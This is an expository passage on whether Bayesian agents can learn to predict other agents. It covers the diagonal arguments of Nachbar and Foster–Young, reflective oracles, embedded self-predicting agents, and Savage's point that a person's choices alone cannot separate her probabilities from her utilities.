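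This view is weaker than it looks. Wyeth and colleagues note that the vast majority of strategies are uncomputable, so neither a machine nor a person following a procedure could carry them out. An observer can also sometimes learn a strategy to which he gave zero probability. For example, if he thinks a coin has some fixed bias and spreads his prior smoothly over all the possibilities, each exact bias has probability zero, yet his forecasts still approach the true bias as he sees more flips.

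A stronger argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) gives a version for two players. Suppose a rule, Bayesian or not, uses any finite history to assign a probability to the next action being heads. We can then construct an agent who runs the same rule on the history so far, plays heads if that probability is one half or less, and plays tails otherwise.

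The forecast depends only on past rounds and is settled before she moves, so her strategy isn't circular. If a computer can calculate the forecast, it can also play her strategy, which adds only a comparison with one half. In every round, the rule gives her actual action a probability of one half or less. She takes that action with certainty, so the forecast is off by at least one half.

The log-loss bound implies that the observer's prior gives her strategy zero weight. After $n$ rounds, his probability for the whole sequence of her actions is at most $2^{-n}$. If he had given her strategy a weight of $w$, that probability would be at least $w$. So $w$ is at most $2^{-n}$ for every $n$, and must be zero. Every Bayesian whose forecasts a computer can calculate therefore gives zero weight to at least one agent whom a computer could imitate.

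In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the observer, wins a dollar if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. Suppose he believes that his opponent plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and considers all values of it equally likely. After seeing $h$ heads in $n$ rounds, he forecasts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. He plays whichever side he thinks more likely, and tails if there is a tie.

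| Round | His forecast of heads | He plays | She plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Tails | Heads |
| 2 | 2/3 | Heads | Tails |
| 3 | 1/2 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | 3/5 | Heads | Tails |
| 5 | 1/2 | Tails | Heads |
| 6 | 4/7 | Heads | Tails |

The Bayesian agent loses a dollar in every round to an opponent who is alternating. The pattern is easy to notice, but he can't notice it because he is certain that she ignores earlier rounds.

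The Bayesian can add alternation to his hypotheses. Suppose he gives a weight of one half to "heads, tails, heads, tails" and leaves the other half on his old prior. His first forecast of heads is now 75%, so the agent who does the opposite of this new forecast opens with tails. That refutes the added hypothesis, and two rounds later she is alternating again. He can add her new strategy too, but that will change his forecasts again, and a different agent will do the opposite of those.

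Choosing his moves by tossing a fair coin would stop the losses, because he would break even on average against any opponent. But it would not improve his forecasts, and he would give up the dollar a round he could win from an opponent who alternates.

### Why a best response leaves the prior

The agent who does the opposite is an artificial opponent, but Nachbar shows that a similar problem can arise between two ordinary players who each want to win. Suppose that both players of matching pennies think the other uses one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss in every round. If the opponent used any of the three, a Bayesian would learn to predict her. But a player who expects to learn should plan to use what he learns. An obvious plan for the player who wants to match is to watch his opponent's first move and play that side from then on, and this plan isn't one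 of the three strategies.

Suppose both play heads in the first round. The matcher concludes that his opponent may always play heads, so he stays with heads. She concludes the same about him and switches to tails. He has now seen her play both sides, so the only hypothesis he has left is that she tosses a fair coin. Against a coin toss, either move is equally good, so he keeps playing heads while she keeps playing tails. He loses a dollar in every round from the second onwards, and he always believes that her next move will be a fair toss.

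Adding strategies doesn't remove the problem if each player allows for the same variety in the other. Nachbar proves this for a large class of games in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2005). Two players with finitely many actions repeat a game forever, see all past moves and discount later payoffs. Each player considers a set of strategies possible for the other. In these games, no beliefs can make both sets learnable, consistent and diverse all at once.

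The players' strategy sets are learnable if, whenever both players use strategies from their sets, each player's forecasts of the next round become accurate except in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. The sets are consistent if each player's set contains strategies that are arbitrarily close to optimal, given his beliefs, and remain close to optimal as the game goes on.

Diversity has two parts. First, if a player's set contains a strategy that randomises, it must also contain one that doesn't, and that always takes an action to which the original gave at least some minimum probability. Second, if one player's set contains a strategy that doesn't randomise, the other player's set must contain its translations, which follow the same pattern but replace each of the first player's actions with some action of the second, again in all but a vanishing share of rounds. For example, if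 Ann thinks Bob might play a certain complicated pattern of heads and tails, it would be odd for her to rule out the same pattern with heads and tails swapped.

The impossibility holds for sufficiently impatient players if neither has an action that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. It holds for players of any patience if the highest payoff each can guarantee himself with a fixed action is less than the lowest payoff his opponent can hold him to. In matching pennies, these payoffs are −1 and 0. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also qualify. A repeated prisoner's dilemma between very impatient players doesn't qualify, because defecting is always best and a player can choose it without forecasting what the opponent will do.

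Nachbar's proof uses what he calls an "evil twin". In matching pennies, any strategy that doesn't randomise has a twin that beats it in every round. If a player considers the twin possible and would learn to predict it, he would eventually foresee losing every round and change his play, so his original strategy was never a best response to his beliefs. Diversity guarantees that he considers the twin possible, and learnability ensures that he would learn to predict it, so consistency must fail.

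A player may think his opponent remembers only the last five rounds. To exploit what he learns about her, he has to remember more than five. If she reasons the same way, she also remembers more than five, and each is wrong about the other. If they allow for a memory of fifty rounds instead, a best response needs a memory of more than fifty. Nachbar connects this with the statistician Philip Dawid's observation that a Bayesian who averages over a wide range of processes ends up with a forecasting rule more complicated than any of them. An agent who acts on that rule will be more complicated too. In the loose wording of the published version's abstract, neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses.

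Nachbar claims only that telling players to keep an open mind cannot rule out a failure of prediction, not that failure is certain or even likely. Norman (2022) argues that the learnability requirement is too strong, because convergence to a Nash equilibrium needs only optimal play to be learnable, not every strategy a player considers possible. With the weaker requirement, learning is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This correction seems fair for two people trying to meet at the same café, but it helps less when an observer wants to predict arbitrary agents, because some of them will not play optimally.

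### Two rational players who cannot predict each other

Nachbar's theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. Foster and Young drop this assumption in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) and reach a more negative conclusion, which holds for every prior and every way of learning from observed actions, Bayesian or not.

In their example, two people play matching pennies for snacks. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a cola or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these. After ten rounds, suppose B predicts that A will play heads with probability 0.127. B is willing to randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected utility for her, which requires

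$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone})+0.873\,u(\text{eat chips})=0.127\,u(\text{drink cola})+0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

B's utilities would have to satisfy this equation exactly. Foster and Young assume that each person's utilities are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game begins. After ten rounds, B could have reached only finitely many forecasts, so the probability that her utilities satisfy one of the corresponding equations is zero. She will therefore play one side for certain, and so will A.

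A and B cannot both predict each other's moves correctly. If A expects B to play tails, A plays tails to match. If B expects that, she plays heads, and A's forecast is wrong. So in every round at least one of them has a forecast that is far from the truth.

That argument works for players who care only about the current round, but the full theorem also covers players who look ahead. It begins with a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Small random amounts, drawn independently from a continuous distribution that both players know, are then added to the payoffs once, and each player sees only his own. The players maximise exactly and may discount the future at any rate. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the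 other, meaning that the average squared error of his forecasts never goes to zero. Play also does not approach a Nash equilibrium.

Both of these players are perfectly rational. They are hard to predict because each responds to what the other has learned. Either could easily predict a superstitious man who always shows heads, so a Bayesian's difficulty in modeling another agent need not come from that agent's irrationality.

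Foster and Young's theorem depends on players optimising exactly. A player who ignores the difference between two nearly equal options might toss a coin to choose between them, and her opponent could then correctly forecast that each is equally likely. The *Belief Learning* survey accordingly limits the theorem's conclusion to exact optimisers. Nachbar's 2003 result, by contrast, still holds when players optimise only approximately and are free to randomise.

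### How much the results rule out

None of these arguments rules out a prior that covers every agent a computer could imitate, which includes every human being if human thought is computable. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so an observer could list them all and give a program of $n$ bits a weight of roughly $2^{-n}$. By the log-loss bound, an opponent whose strategy needs a million-bit program would add at most about 693,000 nats to the observer's total loss. This is a large error, but it is finite, so its average per prediction becomes negligible over a long enough period.

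No computer could calculate the forecasts from such a prior, though. If one could, the agent who does the opposite would also be computable and would have a positive weight on the list, and the bound would then forbid the observer from giving her actual move one half or less forever. So the observer covers every computable agent only by not being one himself. He also has no guarantee against a second observer like himself, whose strategy may not be on the list. Leike and colleagues say that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. (They and Wyeth and colleagues construct priors that do include their equals, using a device they name a reflective oracle.)

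Real observers face a smaller version of the same limit. Someone with an hour to think can hope to cover the strategies of people who decide in a second, much as a chess teacher can predict a beginner's next move. Observers have no such advantage over people who reason as well as they do, as when two grandmasters play each other.

Another objection is that contrarians are rare. To do the opposite of what an observer expects, an agent must know the observer's prior, evidence and method of calculation, and must want to frustrate him. The doctor who ignores base rates has no such wish. This is a good reason not to worry much about the diagonal argument when forecasting what doctors, voters or commuters will do.

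It is less reassuring where people gain from being unpredictable. A goalkeeper who usually guesses right will soon face penalty takers who have studied him, and a tax inspector who always audits the same kind of claim will see fewer such claims. An agent can also defeat an observer's predictions without meaning to. The opponent in the table above could have been alternating out of boredom, and an observer who always says 50% will do just as badly with someone who always plays heads. A slightly better prior would include strategies this simple, but an opponent who defeats a sophisticated prior has to be at least roughly as sophisticated as that prior.

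Philosophers had a version of this debate in the 1960s. Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), argued that it is impossible in principle to predict someone who is determined to be unpredictable, can work out the prediction, and then does something else. His argument is meant to apply even if physics involves no chance and the predictor knows every law and every relevant fact. But it requires the evader to have enough time and memory to repeat the predictor's calculation. Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the predictor and the evader cannot both have time to finish their calculations.

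If the predictor simulates the evader step by step, he needs at least as many steps as she does. The evader simulates him and then does the opposite of what he predicts, so she needs more steps than he does. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one of them will still be calculating at the deadline. If the evader runs out of time, she has to fall back on a guess or a habit, which a predictor with time to spare can foresee. If the predictor runs out of time, he has made no prediction for her to falsify.

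This reply refutes Scriven's claim that one person could be unpredictable to everybody. It doesn't affect the diagonal argument, because the predictor there doesn't simulate his opponent. He calculates a forecast from past rounds and always finishes, and his opponent needs only slightly more time than he does. For any predictor there is an agent he cannot predict, but for any computable agent there is also a predictor who has her on his list. The question "Can a Bayesian agent model an arbitrary agent?" could be about either claim, which may explain why the 2006 answer of "yes" sounded so reasonable.

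An observer could also use incomplete hypotheses. *Fixed points in mortal population games* proposes infra-Bayesianism, which allows an agent to have partial models, as a possible solution to the grain-of-truth problem. For example, the observer might be confident that his opponent never plays heads three times in a row, and use that regularity without having a view about the rest of her behaviour. But he would then differ from the Bayesian agent of the original question, who has a probability for everything.

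### Understanding an agent without predicting her

The results apply most directly to prediction. Inferring someone's aims is different, because an onlooker who watched the six rounds of matching pennies and knew the observer's method could describe his opponent's strategy in one sentence. The observer might even accept that description himself. But if he believes that she always plays whichever side he thinks less likely, no forecast he makes can agree with that belief, even though it correctly describes her decision system. If his forecast of heads is 40%, the belief implies that heads is certain, and if he raises the forecast to 90%, it implies that heads is impossible.

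The same trick works against an observer who treats another person's words as evidence. Suppose a tipster knows whether a share will rise and exactly how the observer will interpret each of her two possible messages. His present probability of a rise is an average of the probabilities he would hold after hearing each message, so it lies between them. She can therefore always choose a message that moves him away from the truth or, at best, leaves him where he was. If he decides that she is lying and starts reading her tips in reverse, she can reverse them too. He can protect himself by ignoring her, just as he could by tossing a coin in matching pennies, but then he learns nothing from someone who knows the answer.

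Predictions about averages are more accurate than predictions about individual moves. Foster and Young point out that an outsider may see regular patterns in the players' behaviour even though the players have trouble predicting each other. For instance, when two players of matching pennies each forecast from the frequencies of the other's past moves, the share of heads approaches one half. The observer in the table also predicts the average well, since his forecasts approach 50%, which is how often his opponent plays heads, but he still loses every round.

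## The view that mutual prediction is possible under a special prior

A prior that covers every computable agent may still leave out a second observer who uses the same prior. Since 2015 a few computer scientists have worked on a prior that also includes such an observer. Nobody can run their construction exactly as defined, but it shows that two agents can model each other without an endless regress.

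### Two programs that run each other

Suppose two programs play one round of matching pennies, and each has a copy of the other's code. Program A wins if the coins match, and program B wins if they differ. If each program starts by running the other's code to predict its choice, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, so neither program ever chooses a side. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where a man tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by guessing what the opponent expects him to think.

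Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that the difficulty remains even when both programs have unlimited computing power. If neither program randomises, they face the same problem as Foster and Young's two snack players, and whatever definite moves they make, at least one must have predicted the other wrongly.

Theorists sometimes imagine an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can settle. The best-known kind, a halting oracle, determines whether a given program will ever stop. With a halting oracle, A could predict any ordinary program. But if B has the halting oracle too, A may be unable to predict B, because the oracle cannot in general answer questions about programs that use it.

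### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues define a different device, a reflective oracle. Each query names a program and a probability $p$, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins, and it may also query the same oracle. Write $r$ for the program's true probability of outputting 1 and $a$ for the probability that the oracle answers yes. For a program that always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle has to satisfy

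$$r>p \;\Rightarrow\; a=1, \qquad\qquad r<p \;\Rightarrow\; a=0$$

If $r$ equals $p$, $a$ can take any value from 0 to 1, so the oracle may answer at random. This exception makes the device possible.

A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code, so we can write one that queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the answer is yes with probability $a$, the program outputs 1 with probability $r = 1-a$.

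If $r$ were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would never output 1, so $r$ would be 0, a contradiction. If $r$ were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1, so $r$ would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So $r$ must be $1/2$, with the oracle answering yes and the program outputting 1 each half the time. If the query used 0.3 instead of one half, the same argument would give $r = 0.3$, and the oracle would answer yes 70% of the time.

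A program can use the oracle to estimate another program's probabilities without running it. It checks whether a probability is above one half, then whether it is above a quarter or three quarters, and keeps halving the range. The estimate can get arbitrarily close, but the program can never confirm that it has the exact value, because the oracle may answer randomly when the threshold equals that value. So the program never gets the certain forecast it would need to be certain of doing the opposite of what it predicts.

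Some programs run forever without producing an output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops, the oracle answers as if the program output 1 with some fixed probability between 0.4 and 0.7. An observer can therefore put every program on his list without first checking which ones stop.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, and they use it to define players who maximise expected utility. With two actions and utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

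$$\frac{EU(\text{action }1)-EU(\text{action }0)+1}{2}$$

This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The player asks the oracle whether it is, and acts on the answer.

In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, A's query amounts to asking whether B plays heads with probability above one half. If so, A plays heads for certain, so B plays tails for certain, which contradicts the assumption. If the probability is below one half, A plays tails and B plays heads, which is also a contradiction. So B must play heads with probability exactly one half, and by the same reasoning so must A, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such players always play a Nash equilibrium, although the players are not defined in terms of one. Each player's model of the world is a program that contains other players and treats them like any other part of the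 world.

Some games have several equilibria. If two friends want to meet at one of two cafés, they might both go to the first, both go to the second, or each toss a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. With one oracle the friends meet at the first café, and with another they meet at the second. The oracle therefore helps determine what the players do as well as predicting it, since their preferences alone don't select an equilibrium.

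### A prior that includes the observer's equals

The players in the 2015 paper know each other's programs and have nothing to learn. An observer usually doesn't know how the other agent decides, so he needs a prior over strategies. That prior should include the strategies of agents who have a prior like his.

Wyeth and colleagues return to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player expects the other to play a "grim trigger", which cooperates until some fixed round or the first defection, then defects forever. Suppose, for illustration, that Ann and Bob each get 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If Ann is nearly sure that Bob will defect in round 10, and cares about later rounds almost as much as earlier ones, she should defect in round 9. That gives her 5 in round 9 and 1 in round 10, while waiting would give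 her 3 and 1. Defecting in round 8 would be too early, because she would get 5 and 1 in rounds 8 and 9 instead of 3 and 5.

Ann's best plan is therefore another grim trigger, which is why this small class has a grain of truth until someone allows for tit-for-tat.

The large class that solves the general problem contains every strategy that a program can carry out with coin tosses and a reflective oracle, including tit-for-tat and the best response to it. An observer can number all the programs and give each one a positive weight, so the log-loss bound covers every strategy in the class. The new property is that the class also contains his overall forecast, the weighted average of all these strategies, because a program with the oracle can estimate the probabilities that every other program gives and average them. The best response to that forecast is in the class too, since choosing between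 two actions takes a single query to the oracle. A Bayesian who uses this prior therefore gives positive weight to his own strategy and to that of any other Bayesian who uses it.

The agent who does the opposite of the forecast is also on the list, and her case shows how the oracle changes the outcome. Suppose the observer gives her a weight of 10%, and his other hypotheses together say that heads is 70% likely. Even if he treats her as certain to play tails, his forecast of heads is 63%, so she plays tails. By Bayes' rule, her weight rises to 27%. If the other hypotheses still say 70% in the second round, his forecast is 51%, so she plays tails again and her weight rises to 55%.

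In the third round, she cannot be certain to play either heads or tails. If she were certain to play tails, his forecast of heads would be 31%, and she would play heads. If she were certain to play heads, his forecast would be 87%, and she would play tails. The only consistent forecast is exactly 50%. At that forecast the oracle may answer her query at random, and she plays heads 34% of the time. As he becomes more confident about who she is, her probability of playing heads has to approach 50%.

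The log-loss bound limits how long she can do better than this. If her starting weight is one in a million, his forecast will differ from one half in only about 20 rounds on average, however long they play. Against a computable forecaster, she could have kept doing better forever. Here she ends up tossing a fair coin, and no forecast can then improve on 50%.

Leike and colleagues built the first large class of this kind in 2016, concentrating on players who do not know what game they are in. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, say that it did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game, and they supply one. If every player is Bayesian and has this prior, then for any margin $\varepsilon$, play after some round closely resembles an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$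 by changing strategy. They also correct the earlier paper's claim that each player must know that the others are Bayesian.

In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round come to play each side about half the time. A Bayesian never needs to randomise, but these players choose their moves by querying the oracle, which answers at random when two actions have exactly equal value.

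Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the class contains randomised strategies with no deterministic counterpart in the class, which violates one of his conditions. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because they draw payoffs from a continuous range, while Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute. Under the first assumption the players almost certainly fail to predict each other, and under the second they succeed, even though computable numbers can come as close as anyone likes to any payoff. Both results depend on whether two actions can be worth exactly the same, which no real player could check.

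### When the players do not know the game

A Bayesian with this prior can still do badly if he has to learn the rules as well as his opponent's strategy. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who do not know that they are playing it or that they have an opponent. The first player, who wins when the coins match, keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first player wins two rounds in three, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

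They keep to their routines because of what Leike and colleagues call dogmatic priors. Each considers it very likely that departing from his routine would lead to a payoff of zero forever. If the second player puts the chance of this at 95%, trying something else is worth at most 0.05 a round to him on average, compared with the third of a point he gets now, so he never tries. Both players have a grain of truth and learn to predict what they will see, but neither learns that departing from his routine wouldn't lead to zero forever.

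Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to his current degrees of belief, and acts as if it were true, instead of averaging over all his hypotheses. He does this long enough to cover most of the future payoff he cares about, then draws again. The second player above would act on the harmless hypothesis about once in every 20 draws. His first win with tails would refute the belief that he would get zero forever.

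Leike and colleagues prove that players who all choose in this way, with a prior over everything that a program with the oracle can produce, converge toward best responses in any computable game. For every margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that a player is within $\varepsilon$ of his best response approaches 1. The players do not have to know the rules, how many opponents they have, or whether they have any.

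But a player who uses Thompson sampling is not quite a Bayesian agent, because he updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule but does not maximise expected utility. He also takes real risks. If tails had led to a payoff of zero forever, he would have learned this by playing tails and then been stuck with that payoff. He would still satisfy the theorem's definition of optimality, which compares him only with the best anyone could do from his current position.

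### Opponents who are not Bayesian

The equilibrium results require every player to be Bayesian or to use Thompson sampling, but prediction requires only a grain of truth. Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An observer who learns this plays paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so at a dollar a round he makes 25 cents a round on average. A player who used the equilibrium strategy of choosing all three equally often would only break even on average.

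The oracle adds very little in this case because the opponent's strategy is computable, so a prior over ordinary programs would also have learned it. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, whichever reflective oracle one chooses, the class includes every strategy whose probabilities a computer can estimate. It covers the doctor who ignores base rates, the neighbour who picks her lunch by horoscope, and opponents who collude.

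The special prior matters when the agent being predicted also models the observer but reasons imperfectly. She might predict him as well as he predicts her, and then overreact to every surprise or refuse to play tails on Fridays. A prior over ordinary programs may leave her out, because she does things that no ordinary program can do. Leike and colleagues' class includes her, since it contains every modification of a Bayesian agent that a program with the oracle can carry out. A Bayesian with this prior can learn to predict a non-Bayesian who is as powerful as he is, and to that extent the construction answers the 2006 question better than a prior over ordinary programs does.

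### An agent that predicts itself

So far the observer has had hypotheses about everyone except himself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give him hypotheses about whole universes, including his own behaviour. They call him an embedded Bayesian agent. He predicts his own next action as well as what he will observe, and revises his beliefs after seeing either one.

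In earlier work, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI (2023), an agent that predicts itself. It keeps its beliefs about its own strategy separate from its beliefs about its surroundings, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two sets of beliefs, so that an agent can treat its own actions as evidence about other agents that may work in the same way.

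Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. He thinks there is a 60% chance that the other player runs the same program as he does and will make the same choice. Otherwise the other player cooperates half the time, whatever he does. Before deciding, he considers himself equally likely to cooperate or defect. If he cooperates, the probability that the other player does too is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. If he defects, the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so he cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the chance of facing a copy is above 3/7, or about 43%.

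An agent whose beliefs about himself and the other player are separate would put the other's chance of cooperating at 50% whether he himself cooperated or defected. He would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so he would defect.

This disagreement is about how to choose an action, so better predictions would not settle it. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its action causes. A causal theorist would say that cooperating does not cause the other player to cooperate, and that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The evidential theorist replies that two copies who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential theory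 partly because it allows these ways of cooperating, and partly because it suits current AI models that predict actions and observations in a single sequence.

Similarity can also help with prediction alone. A doctor who catches herself ignoring a base rate has some evidence that colleagues from the same medical school ignore it too. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring short descriptions already leads an agent to reason this way, without any special assumption. A description of a universe with two copies of one program has to include that program only once, so the prior gives this universe far more weight than any particular universe with two unrelated programs of the same length, although there are a great many universes of the second kind.

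This tendency could at first be a disadvantage for a Bayesian observer of a non-Bayesian agent, since it gives extra weight to the hypothesis that she thinks as he does. Evidence will correct him if the two behave differently in situations that actually arise. But if he always cooperates, he never sees how she would respond to his defecting, so his belief that she would defect too goes untested. Meulemans and colleagues accordingly prove convergence to a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent responds almost optimally to his own beliefs. They need further conditions to show that those beliefs match the real similarities between the agents.

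Self-prediction also creates a technical problem, because an agent who is certain that he will not take some action cannot evaluate it. The probability of what would follow from it is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require that he give every possible history some positive probability, including those in which he does something he would never do. He must also have a grain of truth about a universe that includes himself. They meet this condition either by extending the reflective oracle or by replacing it with a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor.

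### One oracle and no deadline

The weakest assumption in all the work with reflective oracles is that every player has the same oracle. Suppose Ann's oracle predicts that she and Bob will both go to the first café, and Bob's predicts that they will both go to the second. Each oracle is internally consistent, but Ann and Bob go to different cafés. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle critical and say it is hard to see how to justify it. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, who often know without discussion which café the other will choose. Strangers and enemies have no such common ground. The assumption matters less when the opponent's strategy is computable, because such an opponent doesn't use an oracle.

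Nor can anyone build the oracle. If a program could calculate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle answers yes about that same program, it could do the opposite with certainty. The oracle would then have to give a definite answer, and either answer would be wrong. Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on the right values.

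The procedure works through a numbered list of queries. At stage $k$ it gives approximate answers to the first $k$ queries, runs the programs in them for $k$ steps, and checks that the answers fit the outputs so far. When it finds no consistent way to continue, it changes earlier answers. It changes each answer only a limited number of times, but someone who stopped it after a year couldn't tell which answers were final.

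The learning results have a similar gap. The theorem about Bayesian players guarantees that play will stay close to equilibrium after some round, but it doesn't identify that round. Meulemans and colleagues describe the convergence of predictions as very fast. This is true in the sense that the log-loss bound keeps the total error small when the truth is simple, but the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. Suppose that Bob is a grim trigger who will defect in round 739,152. Until then he looks exactly like someone who will always cooperate, and Ann becomes almost certain that he is. Picking out one round in a million takes about 20 binary digits, so his defection could add roughly 14 nats to her log loss, all in the round she most needed to predict.

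Like the shopkeeper, Ann also never learns about moves she doesn't try. If she defects in round 9, she predicts Bob perfectly from then on but never finds out when he would have defected. Leike and colleagues say such ignorance is unavoidable for players who start without knowing their environment. Bob's plan depended on what he expected of her, so she learns very little about his beliefs from her perfect forecasts. Even a complete description of his strategy might not be enough. Two programs that act alike after every possible history give any record the same likelihood, even if the beliefs inside them differ, so no record could change Ann's initial odds on which of the two he was running.

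## The view that behaviour does not reveal an agent's prior

Ann might still hope to infer Bob's beliefs from his actions, and a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage, seems to imply that she can. Savage considered an agent who ranks acts, where an act gives some outcome in each possible state of the world. Suppose the agent's rankings satisfy his postulates, which rule out, for example, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Then there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to the states so that, with some utility for each outcome, the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

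An observer can infer the probabilities from bets, like those on the coin and the wrestler. He lets her choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if a series of coin tosses has some particular result. By repeating the offer with different results and longer series, he can narrow down her probability of rain as far as he likes, without asking what she believes.

This inference assumes that $100 is worth the same to her whichever event she wins it on. Suppose a football fan thinks her team has an even chance of winning, and enjoys money twice as much when they win. She will prefer a bet on her team to a bet on the coin, and Savage's method will imply that she assigns a probability of two thirds to a win. Another fan might bet against his own team, at odds he considers poor, so that the money consoles him if they lose.

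Savage's postulates do not exclude the first fan. They require her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state and to favour the same side of a bet whatever the prize. She does both, since she prefers $100 to $50 whether her team wins or loses. The postulates cannot require a dollar to be worth the same to her in both states, because none of her choices would show whether it was, so the observer has to assume that it is.

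### One umbrella and two beliefs

A woman decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her loss is 0 if it rains and 1 if the day stays dry, because she has carried it for nothing. If she leaves it, her loss is 5 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance of rain is 20%, taking the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so she takes it.

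Now suppose that she believes the chance of rain is 50%, but cares 0.4 times as much as before about what happens to her in the rain and 1.6 times as much about what happens on a dry day. A soaking is now a loss of 2, and a useless umbrella is a loss of 1.6. Her expected loss is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 if she takes the umbrella and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 if she leaves it. These are the same figures as before, so she makes the same choice.

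The observer could not find out which description is correct by selling her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, because she would pay up to 20 cents for it under either one. Under the second, she thinks she is as likely as not to win, but a dollar on a rainy day is worth only a quarter as much to her as a dollar on a dry one.

The same trick works for any agent who maximises expected utility. Let $p(s)$ be her probability for state $s$, and $u(s,a)$ the utility of act $a$ in that state. Choose any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are zero only where $p(s)$ is zero. Then

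$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a)=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,a)\right]$$

The left side is her expected utility with her own beliefs, and the right side is the expected utility of someone with beliefs $q$ and rescaled utilities. The two are equal for every act, so no choice between acts can distinguish the two descriptions. In the umbrella case, the scaling factors are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

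Choices therefore depend only on the product of probability and utility, so an observer cannot reliably infer from them even which states an agent considers impossible. A man who buys no life insurance may be certain that he will survive the year, or he may not care what happens to his money after he dies.

A state can be a whole sequence of days, so the rule also applies to what an agent expects to learn. Suppose the woman takes her umbrella only after a wet day. She may think that wet weather tends to last, and put the chance of rain at 40% after a wet day and 15% after a dry one. With the same losses as before, she should then take the umbrella after a wet day (an expected loss of 0.6 with it and 2.0 without) and leave it after a dry one (0.85 with it and 0.75 without). Or perhaps she always puts the chance at 20%, but another soaking would be much worse while her shoes are still damp.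 With suitable losses, she would then behave exactly as in the first case, but without having learned anything from yesterday's weather.

Most of these alternative descriptions are far-fetched. A person for whom everything, even a phone call from her sister, matters 0.4 times as much when it rains would be very strange, so an observer can reasonably give that hypothesis a low prior probability. But as with Bob's two programs, no number of her choices will change the odds between the two descriptions, so his confidence comes from his own opinion about what people are like.

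### Attempts to separate belief from value

Requiring utility not to depend on the state does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which outcomes count as constant. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) made this point in *State-Dependent Utilities* with an example about two currencies. Suppose, for illustration, that a euro will be worth either $1 or $2 next month. One trader gives each rate a 50% chance and ranks bets by expected dollars. Another gives the higher rate a two-thirds chance and ranks bets by expected euros.

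The two traders agree about every bet. For example, both are indifferent between receiving $2 if the euro ends at $1 and receiving one euro if it ends at $2. The first trader expects an average of $1 from either bet, and the second expects two thirds of a euro. An observer who applies Savage's theorem will derive a unique probability for the higher rate, but it will be 50% if he treats the dollar as constant in value and 67% if he treats the euro as constant.

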